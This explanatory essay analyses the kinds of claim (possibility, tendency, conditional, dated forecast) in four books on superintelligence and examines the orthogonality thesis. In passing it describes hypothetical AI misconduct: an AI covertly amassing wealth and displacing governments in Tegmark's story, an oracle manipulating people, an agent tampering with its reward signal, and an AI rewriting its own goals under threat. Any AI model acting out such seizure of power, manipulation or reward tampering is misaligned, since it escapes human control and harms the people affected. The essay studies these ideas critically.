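# Possibility claims, conditional claims and dated forecasts in four books on superintelligence

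## What are the four books, and what does it take to refute a claim about the future?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but four widely read books published between 2014 and 2020 warned about what might follow if somebody did.

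The four books contain several logical kinds of claim. Some concern what could exist, some what usually happens, some what would follow if a superintelligence existed, and a few include a date or a probability. Evidence bears on each kind differently, so an event can seem to confirm or refute a book when it has no bearing on the claim its author made.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came first. Bostrom, a philosopher, then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In an announcement by the Oxford Martin School (2014), a research school at the university, he said the book aimed to understand the challenge that superintelligence presents and how best to respond. Its central warning is that a superintelligence could control humanity's fate, much as people now control the fate of gorillas, and that disaster is the default outcome unless its makers work out beforehand how to control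 it.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. The title refers to life that can redesign its own body as well as its own mind. People can change their minds by learning, but they mostly keep the bodies they were born with. Tegmark wrote for a general audience and wanted readers to help decide what kind of future to aim for. The book's central warning is that a very capable machine can do enormous harm without malice if its goals conflict with ours.

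In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), argues against the way engineers usually build AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimise. He warns that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will pursue what they did write down at the expense of the rest. He proposes instead a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their choices.

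Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is the only one of the four that is not mainly about AI. Ord, another Oxford philosopher, surveys existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. They range from asteroids and supervolcanoes to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord warns that humanity has gained the power to ruin its own future but not the wisdom to avoid doing so, and ranks AI that does not share human values as the largest risk of the coming century.

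Much of this depends on what goals a machine would have. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because that helps it achieve a final goal. *Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Bostrom never seems to define "final goal" in the book. An earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone values it for itself, but nearly everyone does it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Two of Bostrom's best-known claims use this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, help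 with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

### Four kinds of claim

Careful readers disagree about how strong Bostrom's warning is. Miles Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), takes Bostrom to argue that the default outcome is "likely to be catastrophic". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes catastrophe as only "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines), and the explosion itself as "a serious possibility". Showing that catastrophe is likely takes much more evidence than showing that it is plausible, and different evidence would count against each claim.

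A possibility thesis claims that something can exist or happen, without estimating how likely it is. One example is the claim that a person can swim the English Channel unaided. Several swimmers had tried and failed by August 1875, including Matthew Webb on 12 August, but their failures did not refute the claim, because the next swimmer might be stronger or have better weather. Webb proved it when he set out from Dover again on 24 August and came ashore near Calais the next day.

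The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the classic account of this logical asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A strictly universal statement covers every case, anywhere and at any time. One example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* is "All swans are white", which one black swan refutes and no number of white swans can prove. A strictly existential statement, such as "unicorns exist", claims that there is at least one thing of some kind, somewhere, at some time. One unicorn would prove it, but no finite search can refute it, because the searchers will not have looked everywhere. Denying a statement of either form means asserting one of the other, so to deny that all swans are white is to assert that a swan of another colour exists.

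Popper pointed out that laws of nature are universal statements that rule things out. The law of conservation of energy can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. A claim that something is possible fails if a well-tested universal law forbids the thing or if its description contradicts itself. Physicists reject perpetual motion because such a law forbids it, not merely because inventors keep failing to achieve it. Failed attempts alone do not show that something is impossible.

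An existential claim can be refuted if it is limited to a particular place and time. For example, a few hundred volunteers could refute "There is a unicorn in Hyde Park this afternoon" by searching the park that afternoon.

Claims that something will never happen or can never be done are the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, an airliner with room for ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." The first bigger plane refuted this. According to Bostrom, early AI researchers challenged claims of the form "no machine could ever do X" in the same way, by building a small program that did X. One of these programs, the Logic Theorist, proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a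 foundational work of modern logic, and so refuted the idea that machines could only handle numbers.

Refutation is less clear-cut in practice than in logic, because people have to agree on what was observed. A black bird refutes the claim that all swans are white only if people accept that it is a swan. Popper wrote that nobody can ever conclusively disprove a theory, since a defender can always call the result unreliable or insist that the discrepancy will vanish once people understand the matter better. He proposed that scientists should not save a theory in these ways, and that they should count a theory as refuted only when they have found an effect that others can reproduce, rather than a few stray observations.

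"Milk left out in a warm kitchen goes sour" is a tendency thesis, a claim that something usually happens unless other factors prevent it. One carton that stays fresh for a week does not refute it, because the claim allows for exceptions. The claim should be judged by how many cartons go sour and whether anyone can identify what kept the others fresh. If the fresh carton holds long-life milk and its seal is intact, that is a good explanation, because it leads to a new prediction that could fail, namely that the milk will go sour once the seal is broken. "Something must have stopped it" leads to no prediction, and someone who says this about every exception has made the claim impossible for evidence to refute.

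Popper made the same distinction between good and bad ways to rescue a theory. The standard example of a good one is the discovery of Neptune. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws implied. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it had to be, and found it in 1846.

Tendency claims about AI have the same built-in exception. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose work Bostrom built on, defined the basic "drives" of advanced AI systems as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Armstrong and colleagues judged Omohundro's claims to be much better as warnings of what could happen than as statements of what must. The kind of claim matters because one well-behaved machine would refute a claim that all advanced AI systems must have these drives,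 while a claim about a tendency can survive many such machines.

A conditional claim is a claim that one thing would follow, or would probably follow, if another were the case. An example is the claim that if a river rises past two metres, the cellar of a nearby house will flood. The "if" part is called the antecedent. The claim isn't tested until the river passes two metres, even if that takes a decade. If the cellar then stays dry, the claim is refuted. Had the claim been that the cellar would *probably* flood, a dry cellar would count against it without refuting it. Experimenters can sometimes bring the antecedent about on purpose, which is a large part of what laboratories are for. Many of the four books' central claims are conditional, with the existence of a superintelligence as the antecedent.

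Popper thought that most scientific prediction is conditional as well. In the essay "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* discusses, he contrasted predictions of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place" with unconditional prophecies of the form "Y will take place". Astronomers can make a sort of prophecy when they announce the date of an eclipse because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold, and because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive.

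An unconditional forecast is a claim, with no "if", that something will happen or has a stated probability of happening. "It will rain in Leeds on Saturday" is a dated forecast, and a dry Saturday would refute it. "It will rain in Leeds again" is undated, so no drought, however long, can refute it, and in this it is like the claim about unicorns. Even a dated forecast needs some details settled in advance, such as how much rain counts and at which gauge. Popper insisted that for any serious test "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

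Popper had another argument against historical prophecy, which applies to any forecast about technology. New knowledge changes the course of history, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. This seems right as an objection to anyone who claims to derive the date of superintelligence from a law of progress, but it has much less force against someone who only gives odds. A doctor can reasonably bet that the next ten years will bring a new cancer drug without knowing what the molecule will be. Anders Sandberg's *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, discusses where Popper's critique goes too far and to what extent people can study the long-run future in a falsifiable way.

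A single event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives Saturday a 70% chance of rain, rain would not prove the forecast right, and a dry day would not refute it, because about three in ten such Saturdays should be dry.

### Refuting and disconfirming

Refuting a claim means showing that it is false, while disconfirming it means making it less probable without showing it false. A dry Saturday can disconfirm the 70% forecast of rain, but how strongly depends on the alternative the forecast is compared with.

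If a rival forecaster put the chance of rain at 20%, a dry day had a probability of 0.3 under the 70% forecast and 0.8 under the 20% forecast. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. It measures how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither.

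Someone who began with even odds between the two forecasters should now hold odds of 3 to 8, or about 27% confidence in the one who predicted rain. That is a modest shift, nowhere near a refutation. But if both forecasters repeat their numbers for five Saturdays and all five stay dry, the ratios multiply (assuming one Saturday's weather does not affect the next), and the odds fall to about 1 to 135.

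The same dry day would have *favoured* the 70% forecast over a 90% forecast, by a ratio of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Two people can therefore disagree about whether events have borne out a warning simply because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

Refutation is the extreme case, where what happened had no chance of happening under the hypothesis. The ratio is then zero, so confidence in the hypothesis falls to zero, however high it was before. At the other extreme is the cellar in the dry decade. A dry cellar beside a low river is just as likely whether or not the cellar would flood at two metres, so the ratio is 1 and the decade is no evidence either way.

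Failed searches fall in between. If searchers had a nine-in-ten chance of spotting a unicorn living in a particular wood and found none, that is strong evidence against one living there but very little evidence against unicorns existing somewhere.

Popper would have rejected this approach. He denied that evidence ever establishes a theory as true "or even as merely 'probable'"; a theory that passes severe tests has only held up so far. Bostrom works in the opposing Bayesian tradition, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. The opening chapter of *Superintelligence* illustrates it with a sheet of paper on which each patch is a way the world might be, with sand spread over it to represent probability. When an observation rules out some patches, we move their sand to the patches that remain. An observation refutes a hypothesis when it rules out every patch on which the hypothesis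 is true, and disconfirms it when it leaves those patches with a smaller share of the sand than before.

The Bayesian approach better fits how large theories fare in practice. The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Johann Galle, the astronomer who found Neptune, had pointed a telescope at the right spot and seen nothing. Lakatos answered that nobody would have rejected Newton's theory; they would have blamed the atmosphere or some obstruction hiding the planet. Under Popper's rule, the empty sky would count only as a failure to refute the theory, but in terms of likelihoods it would count slightly against Newton, and a long series of such failures would count heavily.

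The approach is also hard to avoid for events that can happen only once, because Popper's demand for a reproducible effect cannot be applied to the arrival of the first superintelligence. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and this is harder than in weather forecasting. Meteorologists can check a 70% forecast against decades of rainfall records, but no such records exist of how superintelligences behave. Two careful people can look at the same incident with a present-day AI system and assign it very different likelihoods.

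## How can you tell what kind of claim a sentence makes?

The modal word in a sentence ("could", "likely", "will") sets the strength of the claim. A reader can then look for any "if", including one the author left unstated, and any date or number, and ask what observation would contradict the sentence. People who read the same sentence as different claims will disagree about what counts as evidence for it, even if they agree on every fact.

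Russell told Fortson, who interviewed him for *The Times*, that if the status quo carries on, the "likely result" is a world in which the economy has no use for most people. Because he says "likely", a world that carried on as before and kept most people usefully employed would count against the claim without refuting it. The "if" makes the claim conditional, although Russell would have to say how big a change ends the status quo. The claim has no date, so a defender can always answer that the result is still to come. A reader could make it testable by adding "within thirty years", but Russell did not make that forecast.

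A sentence can make a conditional claim without the word "if", because a noun can express the condition. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a sentence from *The Precipice* in which Ord writes that the most plausible existential risk from AI "would come from success" in researchers' ambition to create agents with a general intelligence beyond our own. Here "success" is the condition, and "would" shows that the claim depends on it. The sentence means that if researchers succeed, that success is the most likely way for AI to threaten humanity's future. A century of failed research would therefore not be evidence against the claim.

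Bostrom asks readers not to skip modal words, which are easy to overlook. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a reader's transcription on a blog, quotes the preface, where Bostrom lists the book's qualifiers, from "possibly" and "might" to "very likely" and "almost certainly", and says he placed each one "carefully and deliberately".

A sentence can contain a date and still be so qualified that it is hard to refute. Brundage quotes Bostrom's summary of expert opinion on human-level machine intelligence, which Bostrom's surveys define as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Bostrom writes that it "may be reasonable to believe" that such a machine has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a "non-trivial chance" of arriving considerably sooner or much later. An arrival in 2030, 2050 or 2150 would fit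 that claim.

### The 2014 scheme

Armstrong and colleagues treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement passes their test if people who believe it should expect to observe different things than people who don't. They sort predictions into four overlapping types.

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | Something will happen, often by a date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
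| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, certain outcomes will follow | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow |
| Plans | If someone carries out a plan, it will achieve its goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI |
| Issues and metastatements | Some or all approaches to AI face a problem, or the field as a whole has some feature | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology |

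(A machine passes the Turing test if a judge conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Epistemology is the theory of knowledge.)

Timelines and outcomes are unconditional forecasts, while scenarios and plans are conditional claims. Omohundro's claim about the drives of AI systems falls under issues and metastatements. The scheme has no category for claims that something is merely possible, because it covers only statements that evidence could refute.

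The brain-scanning example shows how a possibility claim can still get into the scheme. The paper says that AI "can be built" this way, which sounds as hard to refute as the claim that someone can swim the Channel. Armstrong and colleagues read it as a plan that will succeed if carried out, so a careful attempt that failed would be strong evidence against it. Anyone applying the scheme to a "can" sentence should check whether the author meant a possibility or a plan.

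### Getting something testable out of a philosophical argument

Some arguments seem compatible with any observation. For these, Armstrong and colleagues look for a testable claim in the argument or the intuition behind it. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that AI is impossible.

Lucas relied on a result by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any formal system that includes arithmetic, there is a sentence G equivalent to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that people can see that such sentences are true, but that a machine could never recognise the truth of the one for its own system.

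The conclusion is very strong, but it puts no limit on what a machine could do, so it is hard to know what would test it. Armstrong and colleagues think the underlying intuition is that sentences like Gödel's cause real trouble for anyone building an AI. They derive a weaker, empirical prediction from that intuition: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs."

Finding hidden assumptions often shows where two sides really disagree. Lucas's argument, for example, depends on the assumption that a real program on a real machine behaves more like an idealised formal system than like a human being. An idealised formal system can instantly prove everything that follows from what it accepts, but neither a person nor a real computer can. Someone who rejects Lucas's conclusion can point to that assumption.

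People can abuse this method by extracting a version of the claim that suits their side. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer opened a satirical guide to winning arguments with the advice to stretch your opponent's claim and narrow your own. Armstrong and colleagues warn against doing either, and say to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version and leave the question of its truth until later. An opponent of Lucas might extract "no program will ever handle a sentence about itself", which is easy to refute. A supporter might extract "some AI will sometimes stumble over self-reference", which would almost certainly turn out to be true.

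Their own version is arguably a little vague too, since it doesn't say how big a problem self-reference will be. Refuting it also wouldn't refute Lucas, because if advanced AI systems coped easily with self-reference, that would count against the intuition, but Lucas could still insist that they did not truly recognise anything.

The claim you extract from an argument is often weaker than it first seemed. Bruce Edmonds, building on the mathematical results called "No Free Lunch", showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His result still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing anyone was worried about.

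The method can also add to the original argument. John Searle's "Chinese room" is a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Searle argued that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing, so no behaviour could refute his claim. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless derive the prediction that a team building an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal team programming an ordinary computer. This requires assuming that understanding is harder to fake than to have. If the brain-like team lost, Searle could blame that assumption and keep his argument.

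### Sentences that fit none of the main kinds

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that human-level machine intelligence "is very likely to be developed" if scientific and technological progress continues, and that superintelligence would follow "shortly thereafter". The first claim gives a high probability and one condition but no date. It would go untested if progress stopped. Even if progress continues, waiting can never refute it, although a long wait would be evidence against it. Someone who thinks human-level machines are very likely presumably expects them within some span of years, and each century of rapid progress without them would use up part of that span.

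The part about superintelligence is easier to test, because "shortly thereafter" means soon after human-level machines arrive. If fifty years then passed without a superintelligence, the claim would be very hard to defend.

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a story, which Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A secretive group inside a company, the Omega Team, switches on an AI called Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. By two that afternoon, it has redesigned itself several times and far exceeds the team's benchmarks. It doubles its money every eight hours by doing online piecework, then builds a media empire. Eventually, an alliance of companies that the team controls displaces the world's governments.

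Tegmark's story gives many times and numbers, but they are all counted from a Friday in an unspecified year. Armstrong and colleagues, discussing another futurist's book, say that a story "is neither a prediction nor evidence for some particular future". They add that the characters' reactions can be turned into scenarios if we assume that real people in that position would react the same way. Tegmark's voters, for example, back the parties that the team has groomed because their own lives are getting better. The corresponding conditional claim is that if a hidden AI made most people better off, most of them would vote for whatever it recommended. As far as anyone knows, that condition has not been met.

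The word "scenario" can mislead here. In the 2014 scheme it means an if-then claim, but the economist Robin Hanson, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, describes the opening of Tegmark (2017) as fiction and quotes the book's own use of "scenario" for it. The book's closing note poses a question about possibility, whether "something remotely like the Omega story" could actually occur, and leaves the reader to answer it.

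In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives an example, which Fortson quotes, of people asking a very capable AI to cure cancer. Within hours it has read all the medical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Like Tegmark's Friday, "within weeks" is not a forecast. The example illustrates Russell's general warning about fixed objectives. A doctor could show that mass tumours would be a slow way to run trials, but this would undermine only the example.

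Another sentence in *Life 3.0*, which Hanson also quotes, begins "Many AI researchers think" and says that life able to redesign its own hardware may arrive in the coming century. It reports what researchers thought, so anyone could have checked it in 2017 by asking them, and later events can't make it false.

Terence Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, lists this sentence among the predictions in *Superintelligence* and describes it as hopeful but possibly naïve: "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence’s opinion whenever feasible." The sentence is a recommendation, not a prediction, so no observation could make it false. But "therefore" refers back to a factual claim, that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics.

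That reason is hard to dispute, since it nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence. Its weak point is the unstated condition that the machine tells us what it believes. Bostrom knows this, and Eden also quotes the book's warning about an "untrustworthy oracle" that might manipulate people through its answers. Perhaps "whenever feasible" is meant to cover such cases.

### How sure the authors say they are

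In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." He adds that he has probably also missed considerations important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. The quoted wording comes from the blog transcription. Brundage, citing the same preface, confirms that Bostrom expects to have made many mistakes.

Even an author who makes a hundred independent points, each with a 95% chance of being right, should expect about five to be wrong, and has less than a 1% chance of getting them all right. Bostrom's admission that "many" of his points are "probably" wrong goes further than that. But it doesn't identify which points are wrong, so it gives readers a reason to trust all of them a little less and no reason to reject any particular one. Critics can still challenge each point on its own evidence.

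Bostrom also says that the alternatives in the literature are substantially worse, including the view that people can reasonably ignore superintelligence for now. To answer this comparison, a critic would have to show that ignoring the subject involves fewer or smaller errors than the book does, as well as finding errors in the book.

The disclaimers about timing are more specific. Bostrom complained in The Conversation that some reviewers credited him with a strong opinion on how long superintelligence would take, when he had none. Russell estimated that it would arrive within his child's lifetime, but told Fortson this was probably wrong.

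### Dropping the "if"

An accurate quotation can leave out a qualifier that appears in a nearby sentence. In The Conversation, Bostrom writes of machines that "one day they will have superhuman intelligence". Taken alone, this is an unconditional forecast, but the next sentence gives the exceptions, such as another dangerous technology destroying us first. Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb and says "We have little idea when the detonation will occur", which assumes that it will occur. A few lines later, he allows that the intelligence explosion might still be many decades away.

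*The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, quotes the passage about the bomb but keeps the condition when summarising the book: true AI, "if it is realized, might pose a danger" greater than any earlier technology. The headlines Khatchadourian describes left out the condition and promised either doom or a reprieve from it. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells a similar experience of Russell's from *Human Compatible*. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell gave the same loose estimate of his children's lifetime and stressed that it was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published it with pictures of Terminator robots.

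Readers can also quote a claim's "if" but ignore it when they score the claim. Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Eden calls this "spot on" because AlphaGo had mastered the game by the end of 2016. The 2016 blog introduces the same sentence with "Eighteen months ago", apparently as a joke about how far out it was. Both treat it as a forecast. But the programs reached that level early because they improved much faster than one dan a year, so the "if" was false and the conditional claim was never tested.

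The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a more consequential version of this mistake in 2016. He asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity, and that Bostrom was wrong. Russell, who had chosen that answer himself, replied with Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Bostrom's case does not depend on superintelligence being near, and quoted him saying that an imminent breakthrough is "no part of the argument". Etzioni's survey asked about dates, so it could not refute Bostrom's claim, which was about what a superintelligence might do if somebody built one.

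## Could anything refute the orthogonality thesis?

A superintelligence's actions would depend on its goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, its intelligence alone would not determine those goals, because more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and in the 2012 paper Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where each point is a possible agent. One of these agents is a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

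Bostrom hedged the thesis in several ways. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not include skill at choosing good ends. He allows that a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, such as respect for human beings.

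*Superintelligence* repeats the thesis almost word for word. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post that compares the two versions, points out that Bostrom had stopped calling the constraints "weak". The post argues that the constraints still defeat the thesis, because indefinitely many goals are too complex for indefinitely many minds. Strictly speaking, indefinitely many goals are too complex for any given finite mind, since there is no limit to how long a goal's description can be.

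The objection shows that "more or less any goal" has no exact meaning without a way to count goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *General purpose intelligence* similarly complained that if there are uncountably many goals, any language can express only a vanishing minority of them. The commenter suggested instead "Upscalability", the thesis that if an agent with some goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This thesis doesn't require counting goals, but it still needs an exception for an agent whose goal is to be stupid.

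### A universal claim about possibilities

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could have nearly any combination of intelligence level and goal. The thesis combines the two kinds of statement that Popper contrasted. It generalizes across combinations, like the claim that all swans are white, but it claims only that the ones it covers are possible, like the claim that a person can swim the Channel. Failed attempts to build a superintelligence whose goal is to count sand would therefore not refute the thesis even for that combination.

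Showing that one level of intelligence cannot be combined with one particular goal would not be enough either, because the thesis is only that nearly all such pairs are possible. A refutation would have to rule out a large class of pairs, for example by proving that no agent above a certain level of intelligence can be indifferent to suffering.

Building the sand-counter would also prove only a little, because it would show only that one combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. Establishing the whole thesis would require an argument that covers most combinations at once.

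Bostrom begins his paper with an argument from the size of the space of possible minds. He says that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but had nearly identical brains and are close neighbours in that space. This is a good reason not to assume that every mind would want what people want, but a poor reason to think that nearly every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. A critic on Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* page compared this kind of inference to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". There are infinitely many whole numbers, but a theorem shows that none has two different prime factorisations. A theorem might likewise show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

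Nobody has produced such a theorem, but that doesn't show that none exists. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this distinction and points out that any physical law would have looked wildly improbable as a guess before its discovery.

### From an ideal agent to one that people could build

*General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong, 2013) is the most detailed defence of the thesis. Armstrong begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is the goal "I want to be much less efficient!" He therefore defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal is too complex if, for example, the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.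 Armstrong leaves out less intelligent agents because one can always make a clever agent stupider.

His argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nothing in the design says what the reward is for. Armstrong argues that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so AIXI could pursue any of them with the same supreme skill. (He sets aside some difficulties about measurement. One is that AIXI pursues the signal, so it might prefer tampering with the signal to making paperclips.)

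No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong next asks which agents could physically exist. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, designing the most effective machine it can for achieving G in our universe. The designer is impossible in practice, but this doesn't matter, because only the machine has to be able to exist.

This step is weaker than it looks, because the most effective paperclip-maker that physics allows might not be very intelligent. If some undiscovered law prevented highly intelligent machines from having the goal of making paperclips, the designer would have to build a less intelligent one. Armstrong says only that the machine can exist if the designer can succeed, and someone who rejects the thesis will deny that the designer can succeed.

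He then lists what that person would have to believe. There would have to be a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, and neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor evolution could produce an algorithm that had it. A human society determined to build such an algorithm would fail even with a million years and huge resources. A rich society determined to achieve G *itself* would fail too, since we can regard the society as an algorithm. Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims. He also says that they all follow from the first, so the length of the list is not extra evidence.

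The example of the society is the most persuasive, because people can work hard and cleverly at almost anything if the incentive is big enough. Armstrong imagines a powerful being that threatens to destroy everyone unless they achieve G. A critic could reply that these people's final goal is survival, not G. Armstrong answers by imagining a machine in which a simple subroutine counts paperclips and threatens to erase the rest of the program if the count is too low. The rest is very intelligent and wants only to survive. The machine would melt down people's cars whether or not paperclips count as its final goal. By Armstrong's informal definition they do, because an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

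Finally, he asks which superintelligences people could build, and distinguishes two ways of denying that these could have almost any goal. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would end up with one of a few goals. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He argues that Convergence is very unlikely because it would have to happen every time, even though the designers would have goals of their own and would do everything they could to prevent it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

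Armstrong also bases an argument on oracles, which are superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions. If someone could build an oracle, they could connect it to a machine with human-level ability and goal G. The machine would query the oracle about the outcome of each possible action and choose the action that best achieved G. Together, they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle, or at least that nobody could use one in this way.

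Armstrong concedes that these arguments work less well against Incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to refute the thesis. He finds it more plausible that some types of goal are theoretically possible but out of reach for human designers. He also says his results make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it.

### Goals that change under pressure

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, found an ambiguity in the 2012 paper's statement that intelligence and goals "can freely vary". The strong orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment. The weak thesis is that more or less any such pair is compatible in *some* environment, which may differ from pair to pair.

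*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives a counterexample that refutes only the strong thesis for the pair in question. An AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips meets a more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems and which can read the first AI's code. The more powerful AI orders the first to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. It promises a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first AI obeys, and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across if it refuses. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the first AI rewrites its own goal.

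Miller and colleagues give gentler examples. In one, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that visibly rewrites itself to hate any share below $80 will probably get $80. An agent has to be clever enough to see this advantage, so its final goal comes to depend partly on its intelligence, contrary to the strong thesis.

These goal changes usually require that other agents matter to the AI and can see at least part of its goal. An AI far more powerful than anything around it would have no such reason to change, so the weak thesis still holds. If instead many equally matched AIs were competing and barely surviving, they might all end up with almost the same goal, one suited to influencing their rivals. Armstrong's version would hold even then, because Armstrong claims only that such agents can exist, not that they would keep their goals. The paperclip AI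 doesn't refute this claim, because it still wanted paperclips when it decided to change its goal.

One defence of the thesis could make it impossible to refute. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". Miller and colleagues similarly say that if a machine tampers with its own record of success, its makers were mistaken about its goal.

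Anyone who always gives this answer can explain away every change of goal. Häggström later acknowledged "a bit of circularity" in it, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. The remedy is to settle what an agent's goal is before seeing whether it changes, perhaps with Armstrong's test of whether the agent reaches similar outcomes from different starting positions. Suppose engineers built a hundred machines that passed this test for a hundred different goals, and that as the machines became more intelligent they all dropped their goals for the same new one, though nobody was threatening or bargaining with them. This would be strong evidence against the thesis, though not proof, because it would be very odd to insist that the engineers had misdescribed all hundred goals.

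### Would a superintelligence have to be good?

The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and therefore want to do it. John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, calls a general form of this the motivating belief objection. In his version, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9*, some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, so a superintelligence must have some goals and cannot have others. If the motivating beliefs include moral ones, a superintelligence would be moral, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

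Häggström calls the assumptions behind this objection the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because three contested views must all be true. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (which Häggström calls moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). In an earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Häggström judged this objection and others "far from conclusive", though strong enough to call for caution.

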